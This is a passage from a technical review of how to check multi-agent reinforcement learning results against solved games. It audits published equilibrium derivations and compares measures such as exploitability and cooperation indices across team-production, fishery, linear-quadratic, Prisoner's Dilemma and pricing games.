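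Yu and Pant illustrate the proposition with a software team of six, in which ω is 30, β is 0.7, c is 1 and each member can contribute up to 10. They calculate the equilibrium effort as 3.5^3.33 ≈ 0.62 and conclude that each member contributes about 6% of its capacity. But raising 3.5 to a power greater than 1 must give more than 3.5. The correct value is about 65, which is again the total the members would like the team to reach. The six members can supply only 60, so each does best by contributing the full 10, whatever the others do. That is also the best outcome for the team, so an example meant to illustrate severe free-riding contains no dilemma. Free-riding would appear with these parameters only if each member's limit were above about 10.9.

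Another example in the same report has five software agents, with ω = 25 and β = 0.75. Yu and Pant give each agent's effort without loyalty as 1.82. The first-order condition instead gives a total effort of 3.75^4, or about 198, which is 39.6 per agent if the agents can contribute that much.

Coopetition-Gym's *TeamProduction-v0*, the documentation page for the four-agent game, repeats the formula but gives different, incorrect solutions of about 6.8 each at equilibrium and 18.4 each at the optimum. At 6.8 each, an agent that moved to 50 would raise its payoff from 56.3 to 72.8. At 18.4 each, the agents would earn 108.3, less than they earn at the true equilibrium. An evaluator who took 18.4 as the optimum would therefore find selfish agents earning more than the supposed maximum.

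The mistakes do not affect the payoffs, so agents trained in the environment still face the real game, and comparisons between their returns remain valid. But the mistakes do make comparisons with the equilibrium unreliable. Pant and Yu use a Nash reference policy as the lower bound for this group of games and interpret a higher return as evidence that an algorithm has found a cooperative equilibrium. If that policy contributes 3.53, agents playing the true selfish equilibrium will earn more than four times its return. On a cooperation index that puts the equilibrium at 0 and the joint optimum at 1, they would score about 0.74 instead of 0.

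### A procedure for checking a derivation

Any reader can find these errors with the payoff rule and a calculator, which is a practical advantage of a game with a published formula. A sound audit has four parts, because some wrong answers pass one kind of test and fail another.

#### Derive the result a second way

The second derivation should not reuse the steps of the first. In the team-production game, one can use the function

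Φ = 6.25 A^0.7 − A.

When one agent changes its effort, the total changes by the same amount, so Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. This makes Φ a potential function, and no agent can gain by deviating alone from its maximum. Φ is 25.8 at the published total of 14.1, peaks at 58.7 when the total is 137, and falls to 55.0 at 200. The peak confirms the total of 137 without using any agent's best response.

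Special cases provide another check, but some do not reveal an error. The published formula and the corrected one agree when there is only one agent, because that agent's effort is the total, so testing only this case would have missed the error. With two agents, the formulas differ by a factor of two.

When β is 1, output is proportional to effort. Each unit of effort then returns 25/4 = 6.25 to the agent that contributes it, at a cost of 1, so every agent should contribute the maximum. Pant and Yu write that free-riding dominates as β approaches 1, but this would require a return below the cost, as in the irrigation game.

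#### Compare the answer with simple bounds

An agent's equilibrium payoff cannot be lower than the payoff it could guarantee for itself. In this game, an agent that contributes 50 gets at least 46.6, even if no one else contributes. The published equilibrium gives a payoff of only 36.35, so it fails this test. The 6.8 in the documentation passes, with a payoff of 56.3, and only the deviation test shows that it is not an equilibrium.

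Published numbers should also be consistent with one another. The documentation's formula for the optimum is the equilibrium formula without n, so the ratio between the two efforts should be 4^(1/0.3), or about 102, whatever the productivity and cost. The efforts given on the same page are 18.4 and 6.8, a ratio of 2.7, so at least one of them cannot have come from its formula. The page also gives a price of anarchy of about 2.5, but the payoffs at those two efforts give 1.9.

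#### Compute best responses numerically

The deviation test above tried a single alternative, which was enough to reject a candidate, but to accept one, an evaluator has to try the whole range. For the equal equilibrium, the evaluator fixes three agents at 34.24, moves the fourth from 0 to 50 in small steps, and checks that its payoff peaks at 34.24. For an unequal equilibrium, the evaluator has to repeat this for each agent. The evaluator should compute the payoffs directly from the rules of the game, not from any equation in the derivation.

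The evaluator should record the best response as well as the gain from switching to it, because payoffs in this game are very flat near the equilibrium. If all four agents contribute 30, one of them can gain only 0.33 by deviating, but it would have to raise its effort to 47. An evaluator who ignored gains smaller than 1 would accept 30 as an equilibrium.

The same test is best run in the environment's own code. According to Coopetition-Gym's documentation, the environment reports its equilibrium and optimum values during play, so a user can compare them with 34.2 and 50. The test can also reveal rules that the formula leaves out. The documentation mentions a light penalty for agents that contribute less than 10, which is 20% of the maximum. The penalty leaves the equal equilibrium intact because it only makes some deviations less attractive, but it may eliminate equilibria in which an agent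 contributes less than 10. An agent that defects from the joint optimum can avoid the penalty by contributing exactly 10, which still earns 208.2.

Reported agreement between a formula and a solver is not enough to confirm the formula without details of the comparison. Yu and Pant compared the two for members with no loyalty, in teams of three to eight, and report agreement to within 5% for 96.5% of 625 parameter combinations. Wherever the limit on effort does not matter, however, a correct solver should give an individual effort three to eight times smaller than the printed formula does, so the solver and the formula cannot both be right as described. The comparison also covered only values of β from 0.4 to 0.6, but the six-member example and the benchmark game both use 0.7.

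#### Look for other equilibria

A solver may stop at one of several equilibria, or find none. Yu and Pant's algorithm starts every agent at half the maximum effort and repeatedly replaces each effort with the best response to the previous round. In the six-member example, the efforts go from 5 to 10 and stay there, which contradicts the 0.62 in the paper's text. In the four-agent game, all the agents move from 25 to 50, then to 0, then back to 50, and never settle, because each agent tries to correct the whole shortfall or excess at the same time as the others.

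Updating one agent at a time solves this problem, but the equilibrium it finds depends on the order of the updates. Starting from 25 each, the first agent moves to 50, the second moves to 37, and the other two stay at 25. These contributions total 137, so they form an equilibrium. Updating the agents in the opposite order gives 25, 25, 37 and 50. An evaluator who ran the solver once would get a correct equilibrium but could easily mistake it for the only one, and then count agents that contribute 34.2 each as having failed to converge.

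Running the solver from many starting points and in different orders can reveal several equilibria, but it cannot show that none are missing. To show that, the evaluator needs an argument that covers every possible outcome, such as the one above that some agent can gain whenever the total is not 137.

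## Solved games that unfold over time

The team-production game is easy to solve partly because nothing carries over from one step to the next. In many situations something does carry over, such as the size of a fish stock or the memory of a partner's last move. Some games with this feature also have known solutions, so researchers can use them to test whether learning agents take into account the later effects of their actions.

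### A shared fishery

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two countries that fish the same waters. In the general version, N fishers share a stock x. Each season, a fisher that catches c receives a reward of log c, so additional fish are worth less the more it has already caught. The fish left in the water then reproduce:

next stock = (remaining stock)^a,

where a lies between 0 and 1. Without fishing, the stock settles at 1. Each fisher maximises its discounted sum of rewards, with the discount factor written here as d.

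To find the equilibrium, suppose that each of the other fishers always takes a share w of the stock. They leave y = (1 − (N − 1)w)x, from which the last fisher chooses its catch. Suppose also that the value of starting a season with stock x has the form K + B log x, where K and B are constants still to be found. The fisher then chooses c to maximise

log c + adB log(y − c),

plus terms that don't depend on c. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = y/(1 + adB). With this catch, both logarithms rise one for one with log x, so B must equal 1 + adB, which means B = 1/(1 − ad). The best catch is therefore

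c = (1 − ad) y.

In other words, a fisher should take the fraction 1 − ad of whatever the others leave. If all of them do this, w = (1 − ad)(1 − (N − 1)w), and each takes

w = (1 − ad) / (N(1 − ad) + ad).

The cooperative solution follows from setting N = 1, since a single manager of the whole stock faces the same problem. The total taken is then 1 − ad, and because the reward is logarithmic, splitting it equally gives the largest sum of rewards.

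With a = 0.9, d = 0.95 and two fishers, each fisher takes 12.7% of the stock in equilibrium and 7.25% under cooperation. If they leave a fraction k of the stock each season, the stock settles at k^(a/(1−a)), which is k^9 here.

| | Share taken by each | Long-run stock | Long-run catch of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 7.25% | 0.244 | 0.0177 |
| Equilibrium | 12.7% | 0.072 | 0.0091 |
| One fisher deviates from cooperation | 13.4% and 7.25% | 0.124 | 0.0167 and 0.0090 |

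Taking the smaller share eventually yields almost twice the catch. From the same starting stock, and counting the smaller early catches, cooperation is worth as much to each fisher as a 27% larger catch in every season of the equilibrium. But cooperation is not stable if each fisher can only choose a constant share. If one fisher takes 7.25%, the other does best by taking 13.4%, because the large early catches outweigh the later decline.

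With five fishers, each takes 9.2% in equilibrium, and the stock falls to about 0.004. *Fish Wars* extends the model to coalitions of countries. *Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction* (2025) compares the equilibrium with a central planner's solution for a resource spread over several sites.

Valcarcel Macua, Zazo and Zazo (2018), in *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games*, reach the same equilibrium share by a different method. They state in passing that the stock tends to zero, which is wrong, since their own shares imply the positive long-run stocks above. The mistake doesn't affect the shares. They also show that the fishery is a potential game when each fisher takes a constant share. When one fisher changes its share, its discounted return changes in proportion to

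Φ = log w₁ + … + log w_N + (ad/(1 − ad)) log(1 − w₁ − … − w_N).

This function has a single peak, at the equilibrium, so agents that adjust their shares by small, accurate gradient steps should reach it. If they don't, the likely causes are poor gradient estimates, steps that are too large, or a programming error.

The size of an agent's catch helps narrow down the cause. Two agents that behave as if d were 0.9 instead of 0.95 would each take 16.0%, so catches of that size suggest that they undervalue future stock. An evaluator should also compare each agent's catch with 14.5% of what its partner leaves. An agent that takes 13.4% while its partner takes 7.25% has learned its best response, even though neither share matches the equilibrium.

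The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so returns become meaningless if two exploring agents exhaust the stock even once. Limiting each agent to 45% of the stock prevents this and leaves the equilibrium unchanged, because no best response to a constant share exceeds 14.5%.

*Kant-Q* (2026) tests learning algorithms in a fishery game that a computer can solve, though no formula gives the solution. Each of the five agents can request one of eight catch sizes, from 0 to 50 tons a month, and the remaining fish double each month up to a limit of 20 tons per agent. The algorithm learned to take 10 tons per agent from a full lake, which leaves just enough fish to refill it, and each agent caught 120 tons over 12 months. The target is a "Kantian" equilibrium, a policy that each agent would want everyone to follow. Agents that reach it have found a good common policy, but one of them might still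 gain by deviating.

### When the fishers remember

In the 12.7% equilibrium, fishers respond only to the current stock. If they can also remember past catches, they can punish overfishing. Suppose two fishers take 7.25% each until somebody takes more, and 12.7% each from then on. A fisher that switches to its most profitable catch for one season gains 0.17 in discounted log catch if the other doesn't respond, after allowing for the smaller stock. Losing the other's cooperation from the next season onwards lowers its discounted log catch by 4.57, so neither fisher gains by deviating.

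With a = 0.9, this punishment sustains cooperation whenever d is above about 0.51. Many other outcomes are equilibria among patient fishers with memory, much as the folk theorem implies for repeated games. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) characterises a class of these history-dependent equilibria in Levhari and Mirman's model and gives conditions under which they are Pareto optimal. An agent that has memory and takes 7.25% may therefore be playing an equilibrium policy. To find out, an evaluator has to make the agent's partner overfish and see whether the agent responds.

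### Linear-quadratic games

Control engineers often study systems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions taken, and costs are quadratic. With several players, such a system is a linear-quadratic (LQ) game. For example, two tugboats might try to hold a barge at a mark. If the barge is z metres off the mark and the tugs move it by u₁ and u₂, its next position is z + u₁ + u₂. Each tug's cost is z² for the error plus the square of its own movement for fuel. Both crews want the barge on the mark, but each would prefer the other to burn the fuel.

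Suppose each tug corrects a constant fraction of the error. If the other tug corrects a fraction k′, the first faces an ordinary single-agent control problem. Let p be its total cost when the barge starts one metre off the mark. Its best policy satisfies

p = 1 + (1 − k′)² p/(1 + p), k = (1 − k′) p/(1 + p).

The equation for p is a Riccati equation, which is standard for such problems. The other tug's equation has the same form and contains k, so the two have to be solved together. In the symmetric solution, each tug corrects 35.5% of the error and has a cost of 1.229. At the joint optimum, each corrects 41.4% and has a cost of 1.207. The tugs free-ride on each other a little, which raises each one's cost by less than 2%.

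With more dimensions, p and k become matrices, and researchers usually solve the equations numerically. LQ games are attractive for testing policy-gradient algorithms because they have continuous states and actions and a reference solution that a computer can find quickly. These algorithms repeatedly change each agent's policy in the direction that most improves that agent's return, holding the other agents' current policies fixed.

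Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) found in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* that these algorithms can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium even in such games. They first proved, under mild conditions, that all players' gradients are zero only at a Nash equilibrium, so agents cannot settle at any other point. But the equilibrium can be a saddle point, which attracts the learning process from some directions and repels it in others. Agents that start from random policies near such an equilibrium will almost surely fail to converge to it, however small their steps.

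To see how common such games are, Mazumdar and colleagues generated two-player games with a two-dimensional state, sampling 1,000 systems for each setting of the cost and control parameters. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient would avoid. In two of these games, they started the players close to the equilibrium and let them learn. The players moved away and settled into cycles, and their average policies over time did not match the equilibrium either. The 25% figure applies only to the sampled family of games, with its particular costs, but it shows that these failures are easy to find.

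Mazumdar and colleagues calculated the gradients exactly, so the cycles result from several agents adjusting at once, not from noise or poor exploration. If agents in an LQ game instead stop changing at a point that is not an equilibrium, the cause is more likely to be the algorithm's estimates or the code. The evaluator can also compute in advance whether the equilibrium is a saddle point, to avoid blaming an implementation for a failure that every simple policy-gradient method would share.

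Researchers have since found conditions under which learning does converge. According to *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026), Hambly, Xu and Yang published a proof in 2023 that natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how much it changes the agent's behaviour, reaches an equilibrium in general-sum LQ games with a fixed number of steps. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) analyses the convergence of independent policy gradient in a class of continuous-time LQ games that are close to potential games. Both results are consistent with the earlier one because each changes the algorithm or the class of games.

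A known equilibrium also lets researchers separate the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of learning alongside another learner. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) studies two traders whose equilibrium has a formula. When one trader followed the equilibrium strategy and the other learned, the learner's strategy matched the equilibrium. When both learned at once, they drifted away from it, even if they started by exploring near it. Since a single learner could evidently find the equilibrium strategy, the drift must have come from the interaction between the two learners.

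Average returns can hide such behaviour. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) tests independent learners on a zero-sum LQ game and reports that the average value of their policies quickly approaches the exact value. But two learners cycling around an equilibrium could have the right average value without ever playing the equilibrium. The learners also choose from a grid of actions that includes the equilibrium actions, which makes the task easier than the original continuous game.

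### Games with very large populations

A mean-field game replaces a large number of players with a continuous population. Each player responds to the distribution of the others, such as how crowded each location is, but has no noticeable effect on it. A policy is an equilibrium if no player can do better against the distribution that results when everyone follows it.

Linear-quadratic games often have explicit solutions. *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (2025) uses one in which both the equilibrium and the cooperative optimum are known, so a researcher can check which one an algorithm has found. For the cooperative problem, it reports errors of between 0.044 and 0.075 in the population distribution, the actions and the value function across four choices of learning rate. *Efficient and Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Control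 Games* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for groups whose members cooperate with one another but compete with other groups.

Exact solutions can also show where a learner is wrong. In *Deep Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Mean-Field Games with Regenerative Reformulation* (2026), the learned value function was accurate in the states that simulated players visited and less accurate elsewhere. A score based only on ordinary play would miss these errors, which could matter because a player that deviates may end up in those states.

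In *Bench-MFG*, Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a suite of mean-field games small enough for a computer to calculate exactly how much a player could gain by deviating. They prove the equilibrium of one game with a short argument. Players choose between two locations and receive a penalty C each time they switch. Crowding reduces a player's reward by at most α per step, so with discount factor γ, avoiding it gains a player at most α/(1 − γ) in total. If C is larger than this, every player should stay where it is.

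Other games in the suite are harder, and the ranking of algorithms varies with the type of game. On one set of randomly generated games with five states, an algorithm that searches with many candidate policies at once had the lowest average deviation gain, 0.23, compared with 1.65 for repeating best responses. On a set with 25 states and a different reward structure, its average was 3.9, compared with about 0.001 for repeated best responses. In another game, players like company and can gather at either of two bars, so there are two equilibria, and two algorithms that did well found different ones.

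Magnino and colleagues also replaced the exact best response inside one solver with PPO and DQN, two common deep reinforcement learning algorithms. In a game about avoiding crowds on a beach, all three versions ended with similar deviation gains, although they progressed differently. Replacing one component at a time shows how much error the learned component adds.

Mean-field games cannot test reciprocity, however. If one player's conduct has no effect on the population, nobody can notice a defection or retaliate against it.

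### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one round of memory

Reciprocity is easier to study in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whose players remember only the previous round. The state is then the last joint action (CC, CD, DC or DD, where C is cooperation and D is defection). A policy is five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each state. Tit-for-tat, for example, opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's last action.

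Two such policies determine the probability of moving from any state to any other, which makes the game a four-state Markov chain. Let M be the matrix of these probabilities, v the probabilities of the four outcomes in the opening round, and r a player's rewards in the four states. The player's expected return, scaled to an average per round, is

(1 − γ)(v·r + γ vM·r + γ² vM²·r + …) = (1 − γ) v(I − γM)⁻¹ r,

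where I is the identity matrix. A computer can evaluate this by solving four linear equations, and can also calculate exactly how the return changes with each of the five probabilities.

Without discounting, the long-run average may depend on how the game starts. Two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating if both start by cooperating, but take turns defecting forever if only one does. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) notes that the long-run frequencies of the states are unique if a player's probability of cooperating is never exactly 0 or 1.

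#### Why simple learners defect

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these exact returns to study learning. In their version, each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator −3. They compared a new method called LOLA with "naive" learners, which follow the gradient of their own return and treat the partner's policy as fixed.

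Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round over 50 training runs, close to the −2 of constant defection. Impatience does not explain this result, because the discount factor was 0.96 and permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation at any value above 1/2 with these payoffs. Noise does not explain it either, because the gradients were exact. The learners did reach an equilibrium, since constant defection is one, but it was worse for both players than cooperation sustained by retaliation.

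Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a formula that helps explain this. They consider players whose actions depend only on the partner's last move, with no discounting. Let ρ be the amount by which a partner's probability of cooperating is higher after the player cooperates than after it defects. If cooperating costs c and brings the partner b, then cooperating more often changes a player's payoff in proportion to

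bρ − c.

A learner therefore becomes more cooperative only if its partner's ρ exceeds c/b, which is 1/2 for the payoffs above. If the partner's two probabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, ρ exceeds 1/2 one time in eight. Most learners first learn to defect, which makes them less responsive and gives their partners less reason to cooperate.

But naive learning can also lead to cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners that all played one another. When every learner had the same learning rate, the population converged to constant defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it converged to a generous form of tit-for-tat that forgives about half of all defections. The slow learners stayed responsive long enough for cooperation to become worthwhile for the rest. A result from two identical learners may therefore be partly due to their being identical.

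#### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

A LOLA agent maximises the return it expects after its partner has taken one more learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policies and Δθ₂ is the partner's expected step, the agent's objective is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · (gradient of V₁ with respect to θ₂),

where V₁ is its own return. Since the partner's step depends on θ₁, the agent can choose a policy that makes cooperation the partner's best direction to learn in.

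Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 with exact gradients, close to the −1 of full cooperation, and −1.17 with gradients estimated from sampled play. Foerster and colleagues also report that, with exact gradients, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. These percentages cannot be the share of runs that ended in cooperation, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated, their average would have been about −1.8, not −1.98. The exact returns are more reliable evidence than the tit-for-tat percentages.

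In this experiment, two naive learners received −1.99 each, and two LOLA agents received −1.04 each. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent received −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. An agent therefore did better by using LOLA, whichever of the two methods its partner used. A more elaborate version that anticipated a LOLA partner received −1.17 against a LOLA agent, which was worse than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA received.

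*COLA* (2022) points out that each LOLA agent assumes its partner is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. The extra term in LOLA's update can also push agents away from a stable point where naive learners would stop.

Tit-for-tat is fragile. If two tit-for-tat players each do the opposite of what they intend 1% of the time, their discounted return with γ = 0.96 falls from −1 to −1.17, and their long-run average falls to −1.5. After one accidental defection, they take turns defecting, and either would do better to forgive. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that only three deterministic one-round-memory policies can be best responses to themselves in every state when exploration is rare. They are constant defection, permanent retaliation, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last action if the partner cooperated and switches otherwise. Tit-for-tat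 is not among them. It is still a Nash equilibrium from the start of the game when players are patient enough, so an evaluator who checks only the return from the opening round will miss that it is not a best response to itself in some other states.

#### Cooperation as a sign of exploitation

A high rate of cooperation can also mean that one agent is exploiting the other. Garrido-Merchán describes William Press and Freeman Dyson's 2012 result that a player with one round of memory can impose a fixed linear relation between both players' long-run payoffs. Suppose, with Foerster's payoffs, that a player cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. In the long run, it cooperates 0.8 times as often as its partner. Its gain over mutual defection is then exactly twice its partner's, whatever the partner does, but the partner still does best by cooperating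 every time.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to act as a learning rule, using exact returns as the training signal. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents using the rule cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. Against a naive learner, an agent using the rule cooperated in 16.4% of rounds by the end, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9%. These rates imply that the naive learner earned about 0.6 per round, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

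To find out what caused this, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the agent's policy fixed at its final version from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the final policy alone did not explain its earlier cooperation, and the agent had drawn it into cooperating by changing policy over time. Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier methods before comparing them with their own, and excluded two that failed the checks.

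## Measuring how far trained agents are from the solutions

An evaluator who knows a game's solutions can compare trained agents with them in several ways, and the results can differ widely. Some measures show whether an agent could do better by changing its own policy, and others show how well the agents do as a group.

### Six measures in the team-production game

The measures below either start from the deviation gain, introduced earlier, or compare the agents with a reference solution.

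| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation gain | Best-response payoff minus actual payoff | How much could this agent add by changing its policy alone? |
| NashConv | Sum of all agents' deviation gains | Are the agents at an equilibrium, and if not, how large are the incentives to leave? |
| Exploitability | NashConv divided by the number of agents | How much could an agent gain on average? |
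| Distance in actions | Difference between the agents' actions and those in a reference solution | Do the agents behave as the theory predicts? |
| Share of the joint optimum | Group payoff divided by the largest possible group payoff | How much of the available payoff do the agents collect? |
| Cooperation index | (Payoff − equilibrium payoff) / (optimal payoff − equilibrium payoff) | How much of the possible improvement on the non-cooperative equilibrium do they achieve? |

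Suppose that four agents trained on the team-production game each contribute 45. Their total effort is 180, so each earns 6.25 × 180^0.7 − 45 ≈ 191.9. The equal equilibrium pays 161.4 and the joint optimum 205.0, so the cooperation index is

(191.9 − 161.4) / (205.0 − 161.4) ≈ 0.70.

But any three of the agents already supply 135, close to the total of 137 at which extra effort stops raising an agent's own payoff. The fourth would do best by contributing only 2, which would earn it 193.7. Each agent could gain 1.8 by deviating this way, so they are not at an equilibrium, even though they earn more than the equilibrium payoff.

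The table below compares this outcome with four others. The distance is the average difference between an agent's effort and 34.2, the effort in the equal equilibrium.

| Efforts | Largest deviation gain | NashConv | Distance in actions | Share of optimum | Cooperation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.2 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 50, 50, 37, 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.1 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 30 each | 0.33 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 0.72 | −0.30 |
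| 45 each | 1.8 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 50 each | 3.5 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is an exact equilibrium but is further from the reference than any other row. Distance in actions is misleading here because the reference is only one of many equilibria. Every equilibrium of this game has a total effort of 137, so the difference between total effort and 137 would be a better test.

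Reporting payoff as a share of the optimum makes weak results look good. Agents at the selfish equilibrium already collect 79% of the best possible payoff, so "94% of optimal" could be a large improvement over that equilibrium or almost none, depending on the game. The cooperation index corrects for this, but it becomes unreliable when the equilibrium and the optimum are close together. In the tugboat game described earlier, they differ by only 0.022 in cost, so an error of 0.01 in a measured cost would shift the index by nearly half.

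The index also depends on a correct equilibrium. With the mistaken baseline of 3.53 described earlier, the agents contributing 45 would score 0.92 instead of 0.70.

Pant and Yu use a different score, the percentage by which an algorithm's return exceeds that of a reference policy. The agents contributing 45 would score 19% against the correct equilibrium. Adding a fixed bonus of 100 to every agent's payoff would lower the score to 12% without changing any incentives. The cooperation index would stay at 0.70, because the bonus cancels out of both differences. The percentage is also undefined if the reference return is zero. This happens in one of the pricing games in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where competition drives equilibrium profit to zero.

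A return above the Nash reference also doesn't show that agents have found a cooperative equilibrium, although Pant and Yu interpret it that way. In the repeated game, whether agents contributing 45 are at an equilibrium depends on how they would respond to a deviation. If they contribute 45 whatever happens, each can gain 1.8 at every step by deviating. If they would all respond to a deviation by switching permanently to 34.2, deviating is unprofitable for any agent with a discount factor above about 0.06. Both groups earn the same returns when nobody deviates, so an evaluator has to compute best responses to their full policies to tell them apart.

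### Why exploitability means less outside two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent that does best for itself also does the most damage. If a pair of policies has zero exploitability, an agent that uses them and plays each role half the time is therefore guaranteed to at least break even on average against any opponent.

The team-production game offers no such protection, because there a deviation gain of zero means only that an agent responds well to its current partners. An agent at the equal equilibrium has a deviation gain of zero and earns 161.4, but its payoff falls to 39.9 if the other three stop contributing.

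Equilibrium policies in a two-player zero-sum game are also interchangeable. If each player takes its policy from a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium with the same value. The team-production game lacks this property. Contributions of (50, 50, 37, 0) and (0, 37, 50, 50) are both equilibria; call them A and B. If the first two agents follow B and the last two follow A, they contribute (0, 37, 37, 0), a total of only 74. Each agent then earns 127 or 90, far less than at either equilibrium.

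Exploitability can also rank outcomes in the wrong order for a researcher interested in cooperation. Agents that each contribute 30 have lower exploitability than agents that each contribute 45, although they each earn 44 less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection has an exploitability of zero, the best possible score. In mixed-motive games, exploitability therefore measures stability, and researchers need to report it alongside a measure of payoff.

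### Exact exploitability in five large games

The largest study of this kind used two-player zero-sum games, where exploitability is most meaningful. Many researchers believed that generic policy-gradient methods such as PPO would do poorly in such games if players also had hidden information. Two learners that keep adapting to each other's latest policy may never converge, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Researchers therefore developed more complex algorithms based on game-theoretic procedures with proven convergence.

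The evidence for this belief was weak. Researchers usually computed exact exploitability only in very small games such as Leduc Hold'em, a simplified poker with 936 information states (situations a player can tell apart). In larger games they relied on matches between algorithms, which are hard to interpret because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that computes exact exploitability in five games with 6 to 27 million information states. One is Liar's Dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The software represents each policy by the probabilities of the player's own sequences of moves, which takes about a thousandth of the space that the full game tree would. It can then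 find each player's best response in under two minutes on an ordinary computer.

They compared seven algorithms in two stages:

- **Tuning:** for each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, or 5,250 training runs in total.
- **Evaluation:** they retrained the five best settings for each combination with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs.

None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the three generic policy-gradient methods, and most were clearly worse. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking. One likely reason people believed the specialised algorithms were better is that the generic methods had been poorly tuned. The generic methods did best when the bonus for randomising had a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01.

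This is strong evidence against dismissing the simple methods, but it doesn't show that they are always better. Four of the five games are similar, and Rudolph and colleagues tested only one algorithm from each of the main specialised families, some of which have dozens of variants. They also stopped every run at 10 million steps, although preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving. They state that they have not shown their hypothesis to be true.

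Their software tests also show why average returns cannot replace exploitability. They ran fictitious play, a classical method in which each player repeatedly responds to the opponent's average past behaviour, for 512 iterations on one version of tic-tac-toe. The resulting policies gave the first player an average return of 0.543, close to the equilibrium value of 0.550, but their exploitability was still 0.287, compared with less than 0.001 for the best methods.

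Readers comparing exploitability figures across papers need to check how each paper scales them. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half the sum of the two deviation gains, but the formula in their software appendix does not divide by two.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) used exact exploitability to test an improvement to PPO. PPO evaluates an action partly by what happened afterwards, so the agent's own later random choices add noise to the evaluation. In games with hidden information, even equilibrium players often have to randomise, so this noise doesn't fade as training progresses. The new method averages over the possible later choices instead of relying on the ones the agent made.

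In three games of the same kinds, with five seeds each, the new method had more than 15% lower exploitability than four tuned baselines and needed about 5% more computation. Fan and Farina report that their baselines also beat the earlier results. But they list 52 million information states for Liar's Dice, while Rudolph and colleagues list 16 million, so the two papers may have used different rules or counted states differently.

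For larger games, Fan and Farina had to go back to evaluating agents through matches. In no-limit Texas Hold'em, their agent won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Slumbot, a strong poker program, over a million hands. If the 19 is one standard error, as it is in their results for another card game, a 95% confidence interval would include zero. Even a decisive win over Slumbot wouldn't rule out that other opponents could exploit the agent.

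### Pricing algorithms between competition and monopoly

Economists use a version of the cooperation index to study whether pricing algorithms learn to collude. Here the cooperating players are sellers, and their customers pay for it. Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2020. Two simulated firms with a unit cost of 1 repeatedly choose among 15 prices. In the one-shot equilibrium, both charge about 1.473. If they maximised their joint profit like a monopolist, both would charge about 1.925. The profit index is

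(average profit − equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − equilibrium profit).

Each firm uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each price in each state. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states. The firms start by choosing prices at random and gradually switch to those with the highest estimated value. Calvano and colleagues found that trained pairs achieved about 85% of the possible increase in profit.

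They attributed this result to learned punishment. When they forced one firm to cut its price for a single period, the other also cut its price, and both then returned to the original level. The firm that cut first lost money overall. This resembles the retaliation that sustains cooperation in repeated games.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of firms and then examined their final policies without further learning. Its index, based on price instead of profit, averaged 0.67. The two indices differ because profit is nearly flat close to the monopoly price. If both firms charge 1.775, the price index is 0.67 but the profit index is about 0.87, so the new result is close to the original one.

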